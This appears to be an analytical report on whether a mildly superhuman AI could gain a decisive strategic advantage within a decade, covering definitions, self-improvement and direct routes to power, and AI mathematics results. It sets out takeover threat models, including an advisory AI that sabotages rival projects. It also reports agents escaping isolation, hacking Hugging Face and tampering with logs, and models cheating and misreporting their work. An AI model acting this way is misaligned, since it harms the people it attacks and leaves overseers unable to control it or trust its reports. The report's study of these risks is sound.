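# Whether a mildly superhuman AI could gain a decisive advantage within ten years

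## The question and why the margin over humans matters

Several companies aim to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all work that takes human thought. For more than a decade, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about whether such a system, or the people in charge of it, could gain control of the world. Much of the argument concerns machines vastly more capable than any person. Few participants doubt that such a machine could overpower humanity if it tried, but they disagree about whether anyone will build one, how soon, and what it would do.

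The case of an AI only slightly better than the best people is much less settled. An AI is weakly (or mildly) superhuman if it beats the best humans across most cognitive work, but people could still match it with more time or more experts. A strongly superhuman AI is so far ahead that even large organised groups could not match it with more time and more people. Other authors set these thresholds differently. The question here is whether a weakly superhuman AI, or whoever runs it, could become able to overpower everyone else within ten years.

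The size of the margin matters because humans may be able to make up a small one by adding more experts. They would start with far more resources than the machine, including several billion people and their governments, factories and armies. Against a strongly superhuman machine, those resources would achieve little. So the usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to win does not apply to a mildly superhuman one, and anyone who worries about the weaker system has to explain where the rest of its power would come from.

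Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that exceeds large groups of human experts on nearly all such tasks. A weakly superhuman system falls between the two.

### A decisive advantage and a mere lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent has one when its technology and other assets are great enough for it "to achieve complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the relevant chapter, presents the term alongside Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to set up a singleton.

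According to EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may need to be safe from every present and future attack. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses "major strategic advantage" for a lesser capability, which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. A group with a sufficiently bad pathogen could have a major strategic advantage without ruling anyone.

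The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows how hard it is to place the line. In the comments under Grace's guide, one reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle that counterfactual, but it is open to argument even though the United States alone had the most powerful weapon yet built.

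*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz's post for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point with later wars. The United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove the government it was aimed at. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology and still turn visitors away. These cases are limited evidence about AI takeover because the stronger side was holding back. A modern army could take North Sentinel by force, but Mateusz is asking what a state would need to impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. An AI without such scruples would need less of an advantage. Mateusz grants that a system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation and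 still be no use for reliably shifting the geopolitical order in one country's favour.

A commercial lead falls further short of a decisive advantage. Grace notes that AI programs could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might run the copies for different purposes. A single firm also starts small. In a guest contribution to the guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he added in the comments that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A reader objected that the team might only need to match those militaries, or to steal wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano thought such a firm was more likely to have its assets seized by governments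 than to get away with the theft.

Christiano's starting figure is out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A leading firm today would therefore need a smaller multiple than Christiano's, though still a very large one.

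### Who would hold it

The holder of a decisive advantage might be an AI acting for itself, towards ends its makers did not choose, or a company or state with an AI under its control. Bostrom's concept covers all of these. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, lists human beings, governments and computers among the intelligent systems he has in mind.

A state could want the advantage for a fairly limited purpose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a government using it to stop all other AI programs by force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a government that wins the race may find that its AI holds the advantage. Even if the AI never rebels, it can be unclear whether the AI or the people using it hold the advantage. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company takes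 its strategy from an advisory AI whose advice keeps working. The company grows too powerful for society to stop, and code written by the AI quietly sabotages other firms' AI projects until the company dominates the world, though the AI is still formally only an adviser.

An actor with a decisive advantage might not use it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, thought that a human project in control of its AI might decline to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, considered an AI more likely than a human group to use the advantage to form a singleton. An AI might also attempt a takeover before it has the advantage. Sotala points out that if several AIs are each preparing to seize power, one of them may do best by acting early despite poor odds, because its odds get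 worse the longer it waits. An attempted takeover would therefore be poor evidence that the AI behind it could win.

### Two routes to power

A mildly superhuman AI could gain a decisive advantage in two ways. It could improve itself first and then act (the "self-improvement route"), or it could gain power at roughly the level of ability it started with (the "direct route").

The self-improvement route is the older idea, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in the 1960s. Building AI is cognitive work, so AI systems that are good at it can help build better ones, which then help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process speeds up, it could produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to strongly superhuman, and it is called fast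 or slow depending on how long it lasts.

Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways to drive the loop. Software improvements (better algorithms, data and code) can feed back quickly, because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once. Improvements in compute, the hardware that developers use to train and run AI, usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A loop driven by software alone would have to run on roughly the compute already in place.

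On this route, the system's initial margin over people matters mainly as a starting point. The system has to be good enough at AI research to start the self-improvement loop, and by the time it tries to take power, it is no longer only weakly superhuman. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives Bostrom's picture of what such a system could do, which includes breaking into software across the world and designing weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet strong enough to beat human militaries.

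Karnofsky does not think the danger depends on any of that, and most of his essay defends the direct route. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still win by coming to outnumber people and command more resources than they do. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Sotala also supports the direct route, arguing that a takeover requires certain abilities, perhaps in social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and that an AI with those abilities that was mediocre elsewhere would be as dangerous as one that excelled at everything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that AIs able to replace human workers could give their developer a large economic lead, with no further gain in capability, and that the developer might convert this lead into stable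 control.

The margin and the state of everyone else's defences both matter much more here. In Sotala's example, how skilled at biological warfare an AI must be to pose a major threat depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological attack, so an AI of fixed ability could be dangerous in one decade and containable in the next.

An AI could also take both routes in turn. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Assessing the routes separately is still useful, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. Proof that AI research has steeply diminishing returns would seriously weaken the case for the self-improvement route but would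 barely affect Karnofsky's argument from numbers.

Rivals are a problem on either route. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that the first AI to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, since others just below that level might be able to resist it. On this view, a small lead is usually not enough, and a large one has to last long enough to take effect. People who grant that a vastly superhuman AI could overpower humanity are picturing opponents without comparable machines, so they concede only that narrower case.

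### When the ten years begin

The ten years begin when the first weakly superhuman general system is in use, even if only inside the company that built it. They may well begin there, because developers use the systems that matter for automating AI research internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that a substantial amount of automation could take place out of public view, so the first months, or more, might pass before outsiders knew the period had begun. A system that is superhuman only in mathematics or computer security does not count, however far ahead of humans it is in that field, although on Sotala's argument the right narrow skill could be dangerous by itself.

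Counting from this point sets aside the question of when such a system will arrive, which is the source of much of the disagreement about AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025) brought together the camp that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who hold that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both camps accepted that "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this will happen, because they think building such a system requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. Their doubt is mostly about whether the system will arrive soon, but a need for slow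 real-world feedback could also hold back later improvements.

A decade is a long time on the self-improvement route, where a fast takeoff would take only months. On the direct route, how much can happen in a decade depends on how quickly the rest of the world is changing. Kokotajlo borrows Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At the bottom of that range, ten years would bring a century of industrial change. Even at the historical pace, a decade could overturn a military balance. Kokotajlo's example is that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No navy conquered the world with these steamships, because several powers stayed close to the latest technology and kept one another in check.

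The best AI systems in late 2026 are well ahead of people at some kinds of work but unreliable at others, so none is weakly superhuman at every kind of work. Chan and colleagues report that these systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them and complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks lasting seconds in 2023. On one problem in AI safety research, they produced better solutions than human experts had. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on a security test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Agents in the group set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into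 the AI company Hugging Face and then tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

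## Definitions of weakly and strongly superhuman AI

Writers use "weakly superhuman" and "strongly superhuman" in different senses. Some mean how fast an AI thinks, some how reliably it outperforms people, and some how many people it would take to match it. A system can be far ahead of people on one of these measures and barely ahead on another.

### Faster minds and better minds

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew an early version of the distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one except that it runs faster. He argued that nobody could safely confine such a mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful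 advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, ten years of thought inside the house would take about five minutes outside it.

Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster, though he found it hard to say what else it would involve. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The example shows that speed cannot always make up for a lack of ability, but it is a poor guide to what a fast human mind could do, because people write down what they learn and use it to build tools. Vinge also allowed that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A fast, human-level AI that was good at AI research might try to rewire itself, which is the self-improvement route.

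Vinge uses "weak" to describe the kind of advantage, however large it is. On work where each step depends on the one before, no number of people could keep up with a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster. That mind would be strongly superhuman at such work under the working definition, in which extra time or experts can close a weak lead.

Nick Bostrom generally defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in nearly every field that matters. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises Bostrom's three kinds. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates quality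 with animals that cannot reach human abilities however intensively people train them, which is close to Vinge's point about the dog.

Vinge's two categories don't include collective superintelligence, which Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on. Bostrom also set a much higher threshold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his account of an AI that first equals a single human, then all of humanity combined, and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", far beyond humanity's combined ability. A weakly superhuman AI has passed only the first of these thresholds.

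### Scales that use contests

Other definitions are based on contests between people and machines. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry in a wiki on AI alignment, Yudkowsky grades performance separately in each domain. A subhuman system does worse than most humans, and a par-human system does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system is better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats all humans by a significant margin, and an optimal system performs as well as possible.

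"Weakly" describes how reliably the AI outperforms humans. A weakly superhuman chess program could occasionally lose to the world champion but would never lose to an ordinary club player. The scale does not specify whether a team of champions could beat the program, so it does not settle the part of the working definition about extra experts. Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. Optimal play is enough in games like tic-tac-toe, where any competent player can force a draw.

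A longer scale from the same circle of writers compares an AI with the people who build or operate it, and takes most of its examples from chess:

- In 1966, chess programs could do nothing that a human master could not do ("strictly infrahuman").
- In 1986, they were still weaker than masters but sometimes played a surprising move ("infrahuman").
- In 1991, a program on a home computer was about even with a strong amateur ("par-human").
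- Just before 1996, the best programs played as well as exceptional humans ("high-human").
- By 2006, they always won ("superhuman").
- Around 2016, they became "efficient", which means that human advice no longer improved their play.

The last two steps are about ten years apart. Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. For roughly a decade after people playing alone could no longer beat the programs, a person could still help one play better. People facing a superhuman AI might therefore still be useful to their own side if they had machines nearly as strong to work with.

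The two highest levels on this scale are "strongly superhuman" and "optimal". Go programs were beginning to show signs of being strongly superhuman in 2017. Masters who had believed they were one or two stones (the game's unit of handicap) short of perfect play raised their estimate to three or four after facing the program AlphaGo. Checkers programs were already optimal by 2007. The levels do not always come in the same order. A program that beats every master by a wide margin might still occasionally make a move that a master could see was wrong. It would then be strongly superhuman without being efficient.

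Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient in both its estimates and its choices. Its estimates would contain no error that a person could predict. For example, if a person could foresee that it might undercount the hydrogen atoms in the Sun because hydrogen is light, it would already have allowed for that. Similarly, suppose somebody predicts that the AI will follow a certain plan. If people can find another plan with a higher expected value of whatever the AI is trying to maximise, the prediction is probably wrong. The AI might not follow the second plan either, since it may know of a better one.

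A weakly superhuman AI might miss a way of gaining power that a good human strategist would notice, or make mistakes that its opponents could exploit.

### Thresholds that developers and forecasters use

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines two widely separated levels of AI. AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI has to outperform well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A system that performed at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between the two, and the report does not divide that range any further.

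Weakly superhuman AI lies inside that undivided range, so their conclusions about ASI may not apply to it. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, to avoid separating individuals from collectives. A very large number of weakly superhuman copies might therefore qualify as an ASI if they worked together well enough, even though no single copy came close.

Any definition based on human performance sets a standard that rises as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and using it. They considered another definition, under which an AI is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This extends the idea of efficiency from chess to all tasks. They decided against it, partly because it might be much harder to meet. People might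 still improve an AI's performance well after the AI alone had surpassed large groups of experts.

Forecasters have set finer thresholds, mostly for AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, defined four levels:

- A superhuman coder completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best human coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
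- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher at the company than that researcher is above the median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth 10 times the median researcher's, the AI's has to be worth 100 times the best researcher's.
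- An ASI has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

The superhuman AI researcher only needs to be as skilled as the best human, and the rest of its advantage comes from running fast and in many copies. In Bostrom's terms, it combines speed with collective ability, and its thinking need not be superhuman in quality.

Later that year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) kept most of these names but changed their definitions. The superhuman coder became the "automated coder", which must be able to replace a project's whole coding staff using 5% of the project's computing power. The superhuman AI researcher must now qualify as an automated coder and also match the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, using 1% of the computing power. It no longer has to be 30 times faster or more numerous.

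The model measures research ability in standard deviations from the median researcher. If s is that distance, a superintelligent AI researcher must satisfy s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]. A project whose best researcher is three standard deviations above the median would need an AI nine above it. No human population contains such a person, so the model assumes a hypothetical unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths. The formula is exact, but nobody could use it to test a real system.

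For general ability, AI Futures Project defines "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as AI that is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice, it must be able to fully automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once using half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must do 95% of those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

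A reader of a later AI Futures Project update complained that "virtually all" is useless without a number, because each further percentage point may be much harder than the last. The 95% threshold partly addresses this, but whether the remaining 5% would matter depends on the jobs in question.

### The dispute over "overwhelming superintelligence"

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, proposes the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that outmatches all of humanity, so that people could resist it only by changing to a similar degree, perhaps by enhancing human intelligence. He wants a separate term because people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that are only somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, and he thinks it is a waste of effort to argue over that usage.

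Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on AI control, objects that "overwhelming" does not describe a level of intelligence, because whether an AI overwhelms people also depends on their defences. An AI might overwhelm people without being much cleverer than they are. Arnold sees this as an advantage of his term, since people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building AI of a given power or by making civilisation more robust.

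Shlegeris also distinguishes an AI that nobody can control from one that people can still control but that could build an uncontrollable successor. He thinks controllable superintelligent AIs could very probably build such a successor within months to years if they were given or stole enough resources. He is less sure that they could do it with very few resources. The distinction matters in practice because people can still limit a controllable AI's computing power and check what it is building.

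A weakly superhuman AI starts below Arnold's threshold by definition. Shlegeris's distinction is more useful here because it draws attention to what such an AI could obtain or build later. Arnold has a related worry that large numbers of moderately superintelligent AIs could together gradually steer more power towards themselves, even if each were harmless alone and useful to its owners.

### Uneven abilities

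Most of these definitions require combining performance on different tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing so is arbitrary. To give an AI a single score for intelligence, a researcher has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. Another researcher could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional errors that few people would make. For example, an image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs but fail on one that has been changed too slightly for a person to see.

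Genewein and colleagues have a single scale in mind, inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. This rule for weighting tasks is precise, but it is only one of many possible rules. The researchers use the score loosely, to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, and accept that real systems may have jagged profiles of ability.

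The term "weakly superhuman" is still meaningful despite this objection, because a system that beats the best experts at nearly everything will rank above them on any scale that does not give most of the weight to its few weak spots. The term is harder to apply to systems that are well ahead in many fields and well behind in others, as today's are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman.

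An AI's average ability can also be a poor guide to whether it would win a conflict. Opponents would search for its blind spots, so a weakness that hardly mattered in ordinary work could badly hurt its chances.

### Room above human level

An AI could be strongly superhuman only if people are not already close to the limits of useful thought. Sotala accepts that the world's unpredictability limits how useful extra intelligence can be, but sees no reason to think that humans are near that limit. Weather forecasts, for instance, become less accurate the further ahead they extend, because small errors in the starting measurements grow. For many kinds of prediction, extending the forecast requires exponentially more measurements.

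His evidence comes from research on human expertise. Experts build mental representations of their field, which let them recognise a situation and see at once what to do. In one case, a firefighting lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, and the floor where they had stood collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in a basement he did not know about. He later worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for the kitchen fire he thought he was fighting.

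Experts acquire these representations through practice with good feedback, which some professions do not provide. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by Shanteau that puts weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots among the good performers, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among the bad ones. In some fields, experienced practitioners are not much better than novices.

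Where human experts perform badly, an AI could be "better than the best human" without being very good. How much better it could get depends on why the experts do badly. If they get too little feedback, an AI that learned from many more cases might do much better, but if nobody could predict the outcomes, it would do little better than they do. Intelligence analysis and judging people would both be useful in a bid for power, and Shanteau lists both among the fields where experts perform badly. An AI might therefore be strongly superhuman at engineering but only weakly superhuman at anticipating what its opponents will do.

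Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence through better simulation and pattern recognition. This makes strongly superhuman AI plausible in many fields, but it does not establish how large the gap could be. Genewein and colleagues likewise think that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AIs, because developers can copy digital systems, speed them up and give them more memory.

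### One system under each definition

Suppose a company builds an AI that does nine in ten kinds of remote job slightly better than the best human specialist. It beats that specialist nine times out of ten and beats ordinary professionals every time. Fifty specialists could match any piece of its work in a few months. It is below average at the remaining tenth of jobs, and expert advice still improves its results. AI research is one of its strengths. It finishes research tasks 30 times faster than the best human researcher, and 1% of the company's computing power can run 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

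| Definition | What it compares | Where this AI falls |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Lead over the best people, and whether more time or experts would close it | Weakly superhuman |
| Vinge | Speed and quality of thought | Weakly superhuman for its speed, with no clear place for its small edge in quality |
| Bostrom | Speed, numbers and quality, across nearly all fields | Faster than people, but too weak in a tenth of jobs to be a superintelligence |
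| Yudkowsky | Reliability and margin, one domain at a time | Weakly superhuman in most domains, subhuman in some |
| The chess-based scale | Contests with its operators, and the value of their advice | Superhuman against ordinary staff in its strong fields, but not efficient |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median person and large groups of experts | Between AGI and ASI |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Skill, speed and number of copies in AI research | Superhuman AI researcher |
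| AI Futures Project | Research taste, and share of remote jobs | Superhuman AI researcher, but short of the 95% mark for general ability |
| Arnold | Ability relative to all of humanity | Not overwhelming |
| Shlegeris | Whether people can control it, and what it could build | Depends on their defences and the resources it can get |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Separate abilities, with no total | A strange intelligence with no overall rank |

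The definitions disagree most about speed. An AI that can do in a day what would take the best researcher a month is weakly superhuman under the working definition if fifty specialists can match its work in a few months. But if everyone has to finish within a day, the specialists may be unable to match it on work that they cannot divide among themselves, so the same AI is strongly superhuman when the deadline is short enough.

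## Testing capability against years of human research

Another way to measure an AI's margin over people is to count the years of research it saves them. Pick a specific result, such as a proof, a drug or a working engine. Estimate when people would have reached it without the AI, and subtract the date on which the AI delivered it:

research-years gained = expected human date − date of delivery

If an AI produces a battery in 2028 that engineers would otherwise have built in 2034, it has gained six years. In this report, an AI passes the "research-years test" if it gains several years in this way.

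Measuring an AI's capability in years of human research is useful because military leads can also be measured in years. The steamships that made the fleets of 1850 obsolete were about a decade ahead of them. An AI that advanced research on an equally important weapon by ten years would give its owner a similar lead, provided the owner could build the weapon. A weakly superhuman AI could do this because people could match its work given more time, and a gain of five years means that they would have needed five more years to do so.

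"Without the AI" can mean a world with no AI at all, in which case the gain measures how capable the system is compared with people. It can also mean that everyone else keeps their own AI systems, in which case the gain measures how far ahead the owner is. When several companies have similar models, a system can be decades ahead of unaided people but only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor.

Part of what the test needs already exists for mathematics. *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The contributing mathematicians guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would need, working full time, for an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from one to four weeks at the low end to three to ten years at the high end. They guessed before anyone had solved the problems, so hindsight could not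 influence them, but they generally stressed that the guesses might be no better than noise. The guesses are also of working time, so calendar time will be longer if the right person is busy with something else.

### Two comparisons with large groups

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI can do exam papers and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI can make new scientific discoveries. Ngo extends the definition to groups, so that a (t,n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

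Google DeepMind's definition of ASI uses a smaller group and a longer period, with tens of thousands of experts (about the size of a whole specialised field) working for ten years. Genewein and colleagues give the experts a single problem and only the technology and textbooks of 2010, so the experts cannot win by building their own ASI. The AI must outperform them in about a tenth of the time or less.

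If 20,000 experts work for ten years, they put in 200,000 person-years, and the AI has one year. An AI that met this standard would finish nine years ahead of a field that started work on the same day. By comparison, fifty specialists could match the work of the weakly superhuman AI in the earlier example in a few months, or 10 to 20 person-years. DeepMind's standard is more than ten thousand times higher.

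Ngo's standard comes to eight billion person-years, which is 40,000 times higher again. It is still easier to meet on problems where each step depends on the one before, because eight billion people can try a vast number of ideas at once but cannot fit ten years of sequential work into one. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that learning higher mathematics from scratch, or training as a surgeon, takes longer than a year. Ngo thinks that people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require understanding the whole.

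Nobody could run either comparison as written, since it would mean recruiting all of humanity or finding 20,000 experts who had seen nothing since 2010. The research-years test is practical because it requires only an estimate of what people would have done, but its result is only as accurate as that estimate.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). By August 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting for a benchmark that he built with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), each problem had to be one whose solution by a human would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step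 of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours, and no internet access or human help.

GPT-6 Astra, in a version OpenAI had not yet released, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and it eventually solved five problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000.

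| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed. These scores may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. When an earlier OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

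Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The quicker of its two disproofs took 27 hours.

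The problem had been open for 95 years, but we can't tell from that when people would have solved it. We can make a rough estimate from Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems, about 54% of which remain unsolved. If mathematicians have had about 60 years to work on a typical problem, they have solved roughly 1% of the open ones each year. At that rate, an unsolved problem has an even chance of staying open for another 67 years.

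That figure could be far too low, because Bloom picked hard problems, which should take longer than average. It could also be far too high, because many problems in the catalogue may have stayed open only because nobody was working on them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. The formula could count decades of human research for a problem that a competent mathematician might have finished in a month. This objection is weaker for the 68, since most of them have had plenty of attention, although some may still have easy solutions.

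Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists which of its 68 problems anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October, 17 had been solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### Hundreds of manuscripts and an unknown number of failures

In that release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Bloom had picked his 68 problems before the release, so the ones the model solved are better evidence than the rest. For most of the other manuscripts, any estimate of when humans would have solved the problem would be a guess made after the fact.

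Companies also choose which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that the public hears about AI's successes but not its failures, and that it is often unclear how much a result cost, how much humans guided the AI, and how much the work drew on earlier literature. In August, for example, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

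Hidden failures make it hard to predict how the system will do on the next problem. They matter less to someone who wants power and can recognise a success. If an AI produces 100 designs and only five work, its owner still has five working designs, as long as they are easy to identify. Lean makes successes very easy to identify in mathematics, but for most weapons, somebody would have to build and test all 100 designs.

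### Three Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, finished the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

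The question had been open for about 90 years, but people had recently come close to answering it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They had shown how to build a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The combined force was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, and they still had to make it smooth. Nobody knows how long that would have taken them, though a year or two is plausible, as is much longer.

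Another team using AI may have been only a few months behind OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Lean-checked proof for a related set of equations by 22 August. They said they also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the Lean code used to check OpenAI's result does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

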